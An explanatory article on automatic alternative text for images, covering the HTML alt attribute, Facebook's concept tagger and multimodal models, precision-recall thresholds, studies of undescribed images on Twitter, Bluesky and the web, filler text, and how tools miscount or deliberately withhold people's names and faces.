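# Automatic alternative text for images: how it fails blind readers and search

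## What alternative text is and how software writes it

Alternative text, or alt text, is writing that stands in for an image on a web page, in a document or in a social media post. A screen reader, the software that speaks a screen's contents aloud or puts them into braille, reads out the alt text when it reaches the image. Its main readers are therefore blind and low-vision people, though search engines can read it too.

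Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) traces alt text to the early internet, when people on dial-up connections could read a line of text instead of waiting for a picture to load. As connections got faster, that reason for writing alt text went away, and people posted many photos without it. Big companies responded with automatic alt text, which software writes. Word, PowerPoint, Facebook and Instagram all offer it.

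### The alt attribute

In the code of a web page, alt text sits in a named slot of the image element, the `alt` attribute:

`<img src="house.jpeg" alt="The house is white, with a boarded front door.">`

The example comes from WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML Standard, which defines the language of web pages. WHATWG requires authors to fill the attribute in nearly all cases. Its general rule is that replacing every image with its alt text should not change the page's meaning. It suggests imagining that you are reading the page to someone over the phone without mentioning that there is a picture. What you would say in place of the picture is a good first draft of the alt text.

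Alternative text should fit the writing around the image. In WHATWG's example, the sentence before the image places the reader in a field west of a house, so "The house is white" continues the story. WHATWG marks "A white house, with a boarded front door" as wrong there because it merely describes the picture and breaks the flow. Software that has only the picture to work from will tend to write this kind of description.

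What a blind reader hears depends on whether the image's alt attribute contains text, is empty, or is missing. If it contains text, the screen reader speaks it, often after announcing that there is an image. WHATWG therefore discourages openings such as "A photo of". If the author has deliberately left the attribute empty (`alt=""`), the screen reader skips the image. *Decorative Images*, a tutorial from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), recommends this for pictures that add nothing, since describing every ornamental border would add noise. If the attribute is missing, some screen readers read out the file name, such as "Image001.jpg". Léonie Watson, an accessibility consultant, points out in Microsoft's *Why you can't always rely on AI when designing for accessibility* that few file names now mean anything to a person.

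An empty alt attribute and a missing one look almost alike in the code but are opposites to the listener. An empty attribute means the author judged the picture dispensable, while a missing one usually means nobody thought about it. WHATWG lets authors omit the attribute only where nobody could supply the text, as with a webcam feed or a blind photographer's own unsorted pictures, and even then it requires a caption or title instead.

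A caption is the visible text beside an image, meant for every reader. Alt text replaces the picture for people who do not see it, so WHATWG tells authors never to use the caption as alt text. The listener would hear the same words twice and still not know what the picture shows. In WHATWG's example, a graph in a financial report can be captioned "Sales graph", but its alt text gives the percentage by which sales rose in each year. Researchers also use "caption" for any description that a machine writes, so "missing captions" in their papers can mean images for which the software produced nothing.

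### Three moments for writing a description

Software can draft alternative text while an author is making a file, as Word and PowerPoint do. The author can correct the description, which then stays in the file for every later reader. The author knows why the picture is there, so this is the best time to catch a mistake, if the author checks the description.

Software can also write a description when someone posts a picture. Facebook and Instagram do this for photos that arrive without one. The poster can replace the description, but many never open the field for editing it.

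The last point at which software can supply alternative text is when a reader reaches an image without any. Watson reports that three screen readers, VoiceOver on the iPhone, JAWS (through a feature named Picture Smart) and NVDA, had begun recognising images themselves. According to *Microsoft Edge’s New Feature Looks to Overcome Corner-Cutting Content Managers*, the Edge browser sent unlabelled images to Microsoft's image-recognition service when a screen reader met them, and could return text in five languages. Nobody who knows the picture checks this text before it reaches the reader, so the software has to indicate which parts of its description are uncertain. When Watson ran Picture Smart on the *Mona Lisa*, it returned a short caption ("Mona Lisa posing for a picture"), then one list of tags that "describe" the photo and another that "probably" describe it. She could have worked out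 from these that the picture was a portrait of a woman, but not whether it was a drawing or a sketch.

WHATWG prefers leaving automatic descriptions to the reader's browser over writing them when the page is made. It advises programs that generate web pages to ask their users for alt text, and to avoid deriving it from material that the browser will also have. A finished page rarely changes, while the reader can update the browser and get better guesses next year. A description that Word wrote in 2019 is still in the file in 2026, even if newer models could describe the same picture better. WHATWG also worries about "phony" alt text. Automated checkers can detect a missing description but cannot tell a bogus one from a good one, so a generator that fills every slot with something stops the warnings without helping the reader.

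That argument is strong for images that no human will look at again, but weaker where an author reviews the draft, because the author adds knowledge that the browser lacks.

### How a concept tagger works

Before April 2016, a screen reader on Facebook gave only the name of the person who had shared an image, followed by the word "photo" (The Mighty, 2016). Facebook then introduced automatic alt text in English on the iPhone for five countries. People were sharing more than two billion photos a day across its services, far too many for volunteers to describe.

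Facebook's system was a concept tagger, software that checks each photo against a fixed list of things and reports the ones it finds. People first labelled millions of example images with what they showed. A deep convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to pictures, learned from those examples to recognise each concept. Facebook then picked about 100 concepts for the launch, favouring things that appear often in photos, that the network recognised accurately and that leave little room for interpretation. The list included "baby", "beard", "eyeglasses", "pizza", "snow" and "tennis".

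For each new photo, the network gives every concept a confidence score. The software keeps the concepts that score high enough, and a separate step builds a sentence out of them. Facebook tried ordering them purely by confidence, and also tried attaching percentages. After surveys and laboratory sessions, it settled on a fixed order. People come first, with a count based on the faces the system detects and a note on whether they are smiling. Objects follow, the most confident first, and then settings and properties of the whole picture, such as "outdoor" or "selfie". Because no human had checked the result, every sentence opened with a hedge, as in "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor."

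Precision and recall measure how well such a system does. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the things actually present that it reports. Suppose 200 photos in a collection show a dog. If a tagger reports a dog in 100 photos and is right about 80 of them, its precision for dogs is 80/100, or 0.8, and its recall is 80/200, or 0.4. Requiring more confidence before the software reports a dog normally raises precision and lowers recall, because it removes uncertain but correct reports along with false ones. Facebook wanted enough recall for the feature to be useful, but it worried more about awkward social moments, such as a blind person commenting on an object that was never in the photo. It therefore included only concepts that the system detected with a precision of at least 0.8.

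By January 2021 the list had grown to more than 1,200 concepts. Hand labelling had been the bottleneck, so Facebook trained the new model on billions of public Instagram images and used their hashtags as rough labels, a method known as weak supervision. It sampled images from around the world and translated hashtags from many languages, which it said let the model recognise weddings even when there was no white dress. A second network, an object detector, located and counted the things in each image. Descriptions now began with a shorter hedge, "May be", as in the typical "May be a selfie of 2 people, outdoors, the Leaning Tower of Pisa".

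Listeners could also ask for a detail panel that counted the elements, gave their positions (top, middle or bottom; left, centre or right) and ranked them as primary, secondary or minor. Facebook had tried words like "big", but people could not tell whether the object was large or just close to the camera. Facebook also chose short, list-like phrasing because it was quick to hear and easy to translate, and offered it in 45 languages.

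A tagger can only output labels from its list, and a list of nouns cannot show who is doing what to whom. The tags "two people, dog, outdoor" fit a walk in the park and a dog attack equally well.

### How a multimodal model writes prose

In 2016, researchers were already working on software that turned a picture directly into a sentence. Facebook was building its own version but judged the technique not yet accurate enough for photos as varied as its users'. Later products wrote one short phrase per image, like the caption in the *Mona Lisa* example. Current products rely on multimodal models, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that accept images as well as text.

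The software usually starts by cutting the picture into a grid of small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. An image encoder, a neural network trained on a great many pictures, converts each patch into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the encoder updates every patch's list with information from the others, so the numbers for a patch of brown fur come to reflect the ear a few patches away. A small connecting network then converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted lists and an instruction, such as a request for one sentence of alt text, as a single sequence.

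The model then writes the text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the image, the instruction and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, then picks a likely one and adds it. It repeats this until it reaches a natural stop. The model learned to do this from huge numbers of images that came with text, and was then trained further to follow instructions.

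A model of this kind is not limited to a fixed list of words. It can relate objects to each other, copy out words in the picture, and lengthen or shorten its answer on request. Microsoft has published descriptions of the same images by its older and newer models. For one chart, the older model wrote "A line chart of revenue". The newer one identified year-over-year revenue growth at several restaurant companies from 2014 to 2018, and picked out a dip at Darden and steady growth at Panera.

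A tagger scores each concept separately, so its designers can discard the doubtful ones. Free prose has no such score for each noun. Each word also depends partly on the words before it, so phrases that usually go together can introduce a detail that the picture does not contain. *Generate richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint for Mac* (Salma, 2026) may include a small example in one of its pairs of old and new text. The old text was "Diagram with lines and circles". The new text reports the equations R = 20D and R = 10D and explains, without qualification, that R is a resultant force and D a distance or displacement. The diagram may support this reading, but engineers also write R = 20D for a pipe bend whose radius is twenty times the pipe's diameter, which would account for the circles.

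### What Microsoft 365 and the social platforms do now

For years Word and PowerPoint used a model named Azure Vision to write a description whenever someone inserted an image. That ended for Windows subscribers on 18 November 2025, when Shireen Salma, a product manager on Microsoft's Office accessibility team, announced a switch to generative models in *Richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint, powered by generative AI* (Salma, 2025). Salma conceded that the old system had high coverage but that its descriptions could be generic. The new models write alt text only when the author opens the alt text pane and selects "Generate alt text for me". The Mac versions followed in March 2026. Older versions under a one-time licence also stopped writing alt text by default, though their users can switch it back on.

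On Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a chip for running AI models locally, Word and PowerPoint draft alt text when the author inserts an image. Salma's *Automatic alt text generation in Word and PowerPoint on Copilot+ PCs* explains that the draft appears at the bottom of the image and the author chooses "Approve" or "Edit". Microsoft states that the image never leaves the device and that this local version works only in English. On other machines, requesting alt text sends the image to a Microsoft cloud model, which handles more than 80 languages. Microsoft's help page says the cloud service excludes Quechua, Konkani, Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and Māori, but its table of supported languages includes all five.

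Microsoft thus replaced automatic descriptions on most computers with better ones written on request. An author who never opens the pane now gets no description, whereas the old software would at least have supplied "A line chart of revenue". Salma's announcement also promises "context-aware" descriptions that better match the author's content and audience. But according to the help page, the model uses only the image's visual content. It can't read the paragraph above the chart, so the author still has to fit the description to the document.

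It is harder to tell what kind of model the social platforms use. Facebook, Instagram and Threads all belong to Meta, and all three let the poster replace the automatic text. The help pages for Instagram and Threads (the latter is Instagram's *Edit the alternative text of your post on Threads*) attribute that text to "object recognition technology", a term associated with concept taggers. The Threads page, which covers both photos and video, dates from 2024, so Meta may have changed the model since. For Facebook, Utah State University's *Facebook Accessibility* tells staff to expect some text in the field by default and to review it before saving. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Accessibility and Instagram* says user-written text is typically more accurate and informative than automatic text, and the foundation gives the same advice for Facebook.

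TikTok was late to offer alt text. In May 2025, its *Celebrating Global Accessibility Awareness* (2025) announced that creators could add alt text to photo posts and that the company was testing AI-written descriptions.

Published guides conflict on whether LinkedIn writes alternative text automatically. G3ict's *LinkedIn’s AI tool suggests alt text descriptions for photos* reported that in 2019 the company was building a tool that used Microsoft's image-recognition service to suggest descriptions. University of South Carolina's *Social media alt text* warns that LinkedIn may add text automatically, while Elgin Community College's *Alt Text and Captions on LinkedIn* mentions this only for the mobile app. Missouri S&T's *LinkedIn posts* states that LinkedIn does not currently generate any. The feature may differ between phone and desktop, or the guides may describe different years. Users can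 check by opening the alternative text field when they post.

### The ways a description can fail

Suppose someone posts a photo of a missing dog, a brown whippet with a red collar standing on a beach, and asks neighbours to look out for it.

- The software may produce no description, and a blind neighbour hears "photo", a file name or silence.
- An omission leaves out something that matters: "dog, beach", with no mention of the collar.
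- In a misidentification the software notices the animal but gives it the wrong name, such as "deer".
- A hallucination adds something that is not in the image at all, perhaps a ball in the dog's mouth.
- Accurate text can still miss the purpose. "A slender dog gazes out to sea at sunset" may be true in every word and no help in finding the whippet, and so it falls short of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which ask for text that serves the same purpose as the image.

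## Images that get no description, or an empty one

A blind neighbour who reaches the photo of the missing whippet and hears only "photo" cannot tell why there is no useful description. The poster may have written no description on a site that doesn't generate them automatically. The software may have run but scored no concept high enough to report. A filter may have stopped it, or it may not work in the neighbour's language. The software may also have filled the field with an uninformative word such as "Image" or "Chart". These failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

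### Pictures that nobody described

Twitter began letting people describe their images in 2016, but they first had to find the option in the accessibility settings and switch it on. Gleason, Carrington and colleagues collected 9.2 million public tweets over five days in June 2018 for *It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (2019). About 1.09 million of the tweets had images, and only 1,144 of those, or 0.1%, had a description. Only three of the 50 most-followed accounts had ever used the feature: Bill Gates, BBC Breaking News and Twitter itself, which had described 5 of its 44 image tweets since the launch.

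A random sample of tweets doesn't show what individual users see, so the researchers also rebuilt one day's timeline for 94 users whose profiles identified them as blind or visually impaired. On average, 4.6% of the image tweets in these timelines had a description. The highest share was 41.4%, but half of the timelines had 2% or less.

The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had written descriptions. Twelve meant to describe every picture they posted. Eight had been in a hurry and forgotten, and five had missed images while writing several tweets in a row. Half did not know of any blind followers. Excluding bots, users in the study who had used the feature described about half of the images they posted afterwards. The researchers rated 83% of these descriptions good or great. Twitter lacked descriptions mainly because most users never turned the option on, and those who did often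 forgot to use it.

Bluesky, a similar network, shows the description field by default, and users can turn on a setting that requires them to fill it in. Digital Seams' *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (2025) draws on 2,851,876 posts with images collected between 14 and 21 July 2025. After the bots among the 100 most active accounts were removed, 19.9% of posts had descriptions, about 200 times the Twitter rate. Other ways of handling bots and duplicate records gave between 18.6% and 21.5%. The visible field probably explains part of the difference from Twitter, but the two counts are seven years apart, and Bluesky may attract people who care more about accessibility.

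The longest data series on ordinary websites comes from WebAIM, a group in Utah that scans the home pages of the million most popular sites every February. Its scanner counts alt text as missing only when the alt attribute is absent, so an empty attribute passes. In 2026, 53.1% of home pages had at least one image with missing alt text (McSaveney (2026), *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*), down from 55.5% in 2025 (WebAIM (2025)).

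The share of images is more informative than the share of pages, because a single logo without a description makes the whole page count as failing. The table draws on WebAIM (2019) and the group's later reports. For 2026 it uses the summaries by Lancaster and Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, and Wissiak, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*.

| Year | Images per home page | Images with missing alt text | Alt texts that are placeholders or repeat nearby text |
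|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36.7 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| 2024 | 55.6 | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| 2025 | 58.6 | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 66.6 | about 16% to 18.5% | 10.8% |

The range for 2026 is an inference. Lancaster and Cutmore report that the share of undescribed images fell slightly while their number rose. With 66.6 images on the average page, both can be true only if the share is between about 16% and 18.5%.

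The share of images without alt text has fallen a good deal since 2019, but the number of images per page has grown almost as fast. The average home page had 12.3 images without alt text in 2019 and about 11 in 2025. Someone listening to a whole page still encounters nearly as many undescribed images. In 2026, 45% of these images were links, so the listener missed the picture and could not tell where the link led.

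WebAIM's count covers only home pages, and it cannot separate human-written text from text generated by software. The problem may be worse on other parts of the web. Microsoft's *Appears to say* (2022) reported that more than half of the images screen readers process have no alt text, though the announcement gives no method. WebAIM's 2021 scan found that 26% of home page images had none.

Most web developers know that images need alt text. In the State of HTML 2026 survey, 91% of respondents said they use descriptive alt text, though a third said they don't test with a screen reader (中村, 2026, *State of HTML 2026で見る、Webアクセシビリティの現在地*). Developers who answer such surveys are probably more careful than most. Microsoft's move to generating descriptions on request may leave more alt text fields blank in Word and PowerPoint.

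### When no concept scores high enough

Facebook's 2016 concept tagger ran on photos whether or not the poster had thought about alt text, but it still left many of them without a description. Facebook required at least 0.8 precision for every concept (the best reached 0.99), and under that requirement the tagger found no concept in nearly half of photos.

A photo's description can be empty because nothing in the photo is on Facebook's list of concepts, as with a close-up of a cello. Adding concepts to the list helps in these cases. The description can also be empty because the network gives a listed concept too low a score, as with a dog half hidden in a dark hallway, and a better network helps with that.

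Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photos show a dog, and the system reports a dog in 800. At a precision of 0.8, 640 of those reports are right and 160 are wrong. The system also fails to mention the dog in 360 photos, so its recall is 640/1,000, or 0.64.

The designers can change the threshold, the confidence score a photo must reach before the software reports a dog. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 photos.

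| Threshold | Dogs reported | Right | Wrong | Precision | Dogs unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,200 | 780 | 420 | 0.65 | 220 |
| Middle | 800 | 640 | 160 | 0.80 | 360 |
| Strict | 500 | 480 | 20 | 0.96 | 520 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes 140 wrong reports but also 160 right ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong report does more harm than 160/140, or about 1.14, missed dogs. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds 140 more dogs but adds 260 wrong reports, so it makes sense only if a missed dog does more harm than 260/140, or about 1.86, wrong reports. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

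If the software misses the dog in a photo, it may still report "outdoor, grass". The photo gets no description only when every concept in it scores too low. If the dog is the only listed thing in the photo, the chance of this is 36%. If the photo contains three listed things, and the software misses each one independently 36% of the time, the chance falls to 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 5%. In practice the misses are not independent, because a dark or blurred photo lowers every score at once. Photos without a description will therefore tend to be plain pictures of one thing, or dark or blurred ones.

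A precision floor affects rare subjects most. In the example, the system wrongly reported a dog in 160 of the 9,000 photos without one, or about 1.8%. If only 100 photos in 10,000 showed a dog, the same detector would find 64 of them and raise about 176 false alarms among the other 9,900. Its precision would fall from 0.8 to 0.27. To get back above 0.8, the designers would have to raise the threshold sharply or drop the concept. A common subject such as a tree meets the floor easily, while an unusual one, which may be the reason someone took the photo, tends to drop off the list.

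#### The case for a strict threshold, and for a looser one

Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, described how Facebook tested its automatic alternative text with blind users. From the interviews they concluded that giving wrong information is often worse than leaving out a doubtful item. If the software mistakes a small woman for a child, a listener who knows that the friend in the photo has no children may post a comment about it and embarrass them both in public. Had the software left the item out, the listener could have asked who was in the picture.

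When Facebook consulted screen reader users again for its 2021 version, they said accuracy mattered most. Facebook (2021) therefore kept a high precision bar and left out concepts it could not identify reliably. It relied on a much longer list of concepts to describe more photos, and reported that this left fewer without a description, but gave no new percentage.

The case for a looser threshold is that a cautious system leaves out too much. Schiller and Farivar also ran an experiment with around 550 iPhone users of VoiceOver who identified themselves as blind or visually impaired. Of those without automatic alt text, 73% said it was extremely hard to tell what the last few photos in their feed were about, compared with 42% of those who had it. In written comments, 29% of users asked Facebook to read out text in images and 26% wanted more detail about people. Others asked for higher recall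 on the concepts already in the list.

Both findings come from Facebook's research on its own product, and they conflict less than they seem to. People who have just heard a wrong description in an interview will ask for accuracy, while people who have spent a day scrolling through images announced only as "photo" will ask for more description. Survey answers may also understate the harm of errors, because people can't report a wrong description if they never learn it was wrong.

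Reading the software's confidence aloud might have avoided the choice between omitting a doubtful concept and reporting it like any other. Facebook tried this and dropped it because participants found that the percentages made the system seem ominous or robotic, and trusted it less. Facebook then introduced every reported concept with the same phrase, "Image may contain", whether the system was right about it 80% or 99% of the time, so only the confidence threshold kept doubtful concepts out of the descriptions.

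A single confidence threshold doesn't work well for all listening, because someone skimming a feed wants a short description with no errors, while someone who has stopped at a friend's photo may welcome a guess. A looser threshold would suit Facebook's detail panel better than the default sentence, provided the wording made clear which items were guesses.

Google made a choice much like Facebook's for Chrome, which can describe unlabelled images for screen reader users. According to Google's *Using AI to give people who are blind the “full picture”*, Chrome gives a description only when Google has reasonable confidence in it, and otherwise gives a simpler answer or none. When the service fails, according to Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome*, the screen reader says "No description available," so the listener at least knows there is a picture that the software could not describe.

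Multimodal models have largely removed this kind of blank, since they can nearly always write some sentence, but that sentence can be unreliable. Microsoft warns that its newer descriptions may be less accurate or less useful for heavily blurred, abstract or low-contrast images, the kind a tagger would have skipped. A product that uses such a model can still withhold descriptions that fall below a confidence threshold, but its designers must add a separate check on the finished sentence.

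### Filters, formats and languages

Some images never get a confidence score. The version of Microsoft's Edge browser announced in 2022 gives the screen reader nothing for images that the site's author marked as decorative. It also skips images smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, very large images, and any that Microsoft's service classes as pornographic, gory or sexually suggestive.

There are good reasons for each rule, but each has drawbacks. Descriptions of tiny images would mostly be noise, but a tiny image may be the basket icon that leads to the checkout. A filter on gore spares some listeners and also withholds the description of a news photograph that sighted readers of the same article can see. The filter on sexual images assumes that nobody wants them described, although the Bluesky count found many highly detailed descriptions of such pictures, written by the people who posted them.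 Companies also block single labels after offensive mistakes, which leaves more images without a description.

Other images get no description because the system was not built to handle them. Google's *More accessible web images arrive in 10 new languages* explains that Chrome's feature was for natural images and was unlikely to produce anything for sketches, cartoons, memes or screenshots. Digital Seams noticed that a huge proportion of the images on Bluesky were screenshots of text from other social networks. Character recognition, which copies out the words in a picture, is more useful for these than a description. Edge offered it in over 120 languages in 2022, far more than it could write descriptions in.

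An image may get no description if the tool doesn't support the language. Google's help page lists 16 languages for Chrome's image descriptions, all European except Hindi, Indonesian and Turkish. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese are not on the list.

Whether an image gets a description can also depend on the device. Edge's descriptions did not work on phones at launch. Facebook's began on phones only, and project lead Shaomei Wu explained in AccessWorld's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text* that screen reader users on the website would have to wait. A blind person could hear a photo's description on an iPhone but nothing for the same photo on a laptop. Most of these are limits of a particular product at a particular date, and newer models handle screenshots and many more languages well. The filters are company policy, so a better model alone will not remove them.

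### Filler text

Filler is text that would fit many other images equally well. Fondazione LIA, which works on accessible publishing in Italy, gives several examples in *We tested Edge’s new feature to provide automatic alt texts for images*. Edge's descriptions of photographs ranged from fairly good to very good, but it described both an infographic and an extract from a comic as "diagram". For graphs, it named the type, such as a bar graph or pie chart, and transcribed any text inside. LIA attributed these results to developers optimising the systems for photographs, which it had also found in a 2019 pilot project.

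Bots also produce a lot of filler. In the Bluesky count, "Product image" appeared repeatedly, as did frames from television programmes described only by episode and frame number. On Twitter, Gleason and colleagues rated 1,000 descriptions from a sample that included bots and judged 32.6% irrelevant to the image. After they removed 19 accounts that were bots or behaved like them, the figure in a new sample was 1.1%. People write filler too, but more often by repeating the text of their post. One person posted a photo with the words "Trailering training class in Henderson yesterday" and pasted the same sentence into the description.

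Newer models can write longer filler. Digital Seams relays an example in which the scene from *Jurassic Park* where a velociraptor breathes on a window was described as "a close up of a circular object with a reflection of a wave". The description is fluent and sounds specific, but a listener could not identify the film from it.

#### Whether filler is worse than silence

Microsoft argued in 2022 that for screen reader users some description is often better than no context, and LIA agreed. The argument has some merit, since even "Chart" tells a student that the page has a chart, and the student can then ask a classmate what it shows. If the alt attribute is missing, the student may hear a file name instead, which is no better and takes longer to listen to.

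Filler alt text, which WHATWG calls "phony", hides the lack of a description from accessibility checkers. The W3C treats both a missing alt attribute and placeholder text as failures of its accessibility guidelines (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining alt text*). But a program can find placeholders only by comparing the text with a list of known placeholders or with the words nearby. WebAIM does this for entries such as "image", "graphic" and file names, and counts the results separately from missing alt text. Such a list would not catch "a person standing in front of a building" as the alt text for a portrait of the company's founder.

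Gullo (2026) estimates in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that automated tools catch at most about half of accessibility problems, so a page can score 100% and still be unusable with a screen reader. McSaveney makes the same complaint about pages that AI coding tools have filled with needless or wrong labels. Some of the fall in WebAIM's missing-text figures could therefore come from software that fills fields with vague phrases. The falling share of placeholders in the last column of the table is evidence against this, but only for phrases that WebAIM's scanner can recognise.

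Filler alt text can also prevent a browser from supplying an automatic description. If a website's software has written "image" in the alt attribute, Edge treats the picture as labelled and doesn't request a description. Microsoft acknowledged this in 2022 and listed unhelpful labels as an area for improvement. If a publishing system filled every blank alt field with "picture", the site would have no missing alt text, but its blind readers would lose the automatic descriptions they had been getting.

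The harm depends on where the software puts the words. If a browser generates "Appears to be: diagram" when the reader reaches the image, checkers can still flag the missing alt text, and even a vague phrase is usually better than nothing. But once a program saves "Diagram" in the file as alt text, checkers stop flagging the image and most browsers won't try to describe it. For any image that matters to the page, stored filler is therefore worse than a missing attribute.

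An empty alt attribute on an image that needs a description is worse than a missing one, because the listener does not learn that the picture exists, and neither Edge nor WebAIM's scanner treats the description as missing. Software that cannot describe an image should therefore omit the attribute rather than leave it empty, so that the accessibility checker still reports the image. It should also ask the author for a description.

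## People left out of descriptions

Automatic descriptions can leave out the people in a photo. The software may not detect someone at all, such as a hiker with her back to the camera, so the listener hears only "mountain, sky, outdoor". It may detect people but miscount them or omit them from the description. It may also report "a person" and leave out what a sighted viewer would notice first, such as who it is, what they are doing or that they have a prosthetic leg. Better image recognition helps with missed people and wrong counts, but less with missing names and identities, because companies often withhold those on purpose.

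### Counting people by their faces

Facebook's 2016 concept tagger counted people by counting faces. This was a reasonable shortcut because faces vary less between photos than bodies, which may be seated, bent over or half hidden behind a table.

The count is wrong when someone's face isn't visible. If a birthday photo shows seven people and two have their backs to the camera, a face counter finds five. Helmets, masks and hands can also hide faces, and a framed portrait on the wall can raise the count. If nobody faces the camera, the count is zero, and the description mentions only objects unless the tagger picks up some other sign of a person, such as "child". The description of a wedding photo could leave out the bride if she was photographed from behind.

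Facebook's 2021 version counted people with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector that detects whole people. The first stage proposes regions of the picture that probably contain something, and the second labels each region and adjusts its borders. The count is the number of regions labelled "person" with enough confidence, so it can include someone whose back is turned. However, a person far from the camera may score too low to be counted. Detectors of this type also delete regions that overlap heavily, to avoid counting one thing twice, so two people hugging may be counted as one.

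Perkins Access' *Why you shouldn’t rely on AI for your alt text* gives an example from Facebook's newer system. A man walking with one woman turns to look at another, his lips pursed as if whistling, while his companion stares at him in dismay. Facebook's text was "May be an image of 4 people, people standing and outdoors." The photo shows three people in front and at least nine in total, counting the blurred figures in the background. The detector most likely found the three in front and one of the people behind them.

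"Nine people" would have been accurate but no more useful. Counting the people in a photo usually means deciding which of them the photo is about, and software can only estimate that from size, position and focus. Facebook announced in 2021 that instead of "5 people" its system could report two people in the center and three scattered toward the edges, which implies that the two are the subject. But it put positions in the detail panel, which the listener has to open. Even "3 people" would not have conveyed the joke, which depends on who is looking at whom.

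Multimodal models can describe how people look and react, but they still miscount. Anthropic's current documentation, *Vision*, warns that Claude models give only approximate counts, especially of many small objects. This rarely matters for a crowd, but in a family portrait, "six people" instead of seven may make a listener wonder who was missing.

### Three tools against six writers

In *AI-generated alt-text* (2023), Laura Larrimore of the US State Department and Teresa Verigan of the US Patent and Trademark Office compared software with people in a test that shows all three omissions. They chose five images of the sort found on government websites: an official portrait of Colin Powell, firefighters at work, a woman with a flashlight in a dark kitchen, an illustrated logo and a line graph of patents.

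Three experts, who averaged seven years of experience writing alt text, described each image. So did three novices: two high school interns and a newly hired graphic designer. Both groups got a short tutorial. The automatic descriptions came from Microsoft Word, GenAlt (a Chrome extension for readers who come across undescribed images) and Alt.ai (a paid add-on for website authors). Larrimore and Verigan added one wildly inaccurate description per image to check the raters.

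The survey went to government mailing lists without mentioning AI and got 702 responses. A score of 1 meant the text was wrong, 3 that it was acceptable but missed important details, and 5 that it was highly accurate. Descriptions by experts averaged 3.8, those by novices 3.0, those by the software 1.9, and the deliberately wrong ones 1.

| Image | Best human description | Alt.ai | Word | GenAlt |
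|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of Colin Powell | 4.82 | 2.38 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Firefighters | 3.79 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.27 |
| Woman with flashlight | 4.64 | 2.48 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| Logo | 4.66 | 2.01 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| Line graph | 4.20 | 2.11 | 1.19 | 2.11 |

No machine description of any image scored as high as 3. On the three photographs of people, only one human description scored below a machine's. A novice's "A man smiling in front of the United States flags" got 2.18, while Alt.ai's description of the same portrait got 2.38.

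The woman in the kitchen has a prosthetic leg. Word described her as "A person wearing a mask and holding a clipboard", which scored almost as low as a description written to be wrong. GenAlt produced "An image of 1 person." Alt.ai got the scene right ("A woman opening a drawer in a kitchen at night") but left out the leg. The three human-written descriptions that mentioned the leg averaged 4.46, and the three that didn't averaged 3.0, though with so few descriptions, other differences in wording could explain part of that gap. The photo probably came from a set of Consumer Product Safety Commission images about home safety for Americans with disabilities, which is listed in the slides' references, so the leg may well be the reason the picture exists.

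In the firefighter photo, five of the six human writers counted four firefighters, while GenAlt generated "3 people, fire and text". The writers were guessing about other details, placing the fire on an aircraft, under an oil tank or in an industrial area. One rater complained that every description was wrong because the hose was spraying foam, not water.

None of the tools named Colin Powell. The scores suggest that a name helps much more alongside a description than alone. Two writers who wrote only "Colin Powell" got 2.83 and 2.82, and an expert who described his smile, glasses, suit and flag without naming him got 2.86. The novice who gave both his name and his appearance got 4.82, the highest score in the test.

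Only 19% of the raters regularly used alt text to understand images, so the scores mostly reflect the opinions of people who write it. The raters also saw each image without the page around it. The tools date from 2023, when Word used a system that Microsoft has since replaced with generative models, so the 1.9 score doesn't describe the quality of automatic alt text today. But the missing name is still relevant, because newer software often leaves names out by design.

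### Names and faces withheld on purpose

When Facebook developed its first automatic alt text, face recognition was among the features that blind participants asked for most. The company withheld it to protect other users' privacy. Matt King, an accessibility specialist there, was frustrated that the software did not identify Donald Trump in a picture when everyone else could see him.

Facebook later added names for people who had opted in. Tech4Good Awards' *Be My Eyes* explains that Facebook's software calculated a number, called a template, from a user's profile picture and tagged photos, then compared new photos with it. A screen reader user could hear which friends were in a picture even if nobody had tagged them. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the templates. Its automatic alt text could still report that a person was in the photo, but not who it was.

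Deleting the face templates was a loss for blind users. A description like "2 people, smiling" gives them little information about a friend's photo, while sighted friends can still recognize the faces. The case for deletion is that such a system also affects people who hadn't opted in. To find those who had, it has to examine the faces in photos that may also show people who hadn't, and a company that holds templates for a large part of the population can use them for other purposes. People who post photos can still add names to the description by hand.

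Microsoft goes further and blurs faces. On its help page for Word and PowerPoint, it says it does this for privacy and that it can make descriptions less detailed. Blurring leaves clothes, posture and setting visible but can remove a smile, a wink or the direction of someone's gaze, which are the whole point of a photo like Perkins Access's. Microsoft also warns against using the feature to identify people, read their emotions or determine sensitive attributes, so an author who inserts a staff portrait should expect to type the person's name.

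An image description tool can refuse to name a person without blurring their face. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, was testing Be My AI, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, reports that the tool suddenly began blocking every image with a face in it. He thought the privacy concerns had some basis, since it had once given him a person's name without his asking. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was masking faces and had disabled descriptions of people.

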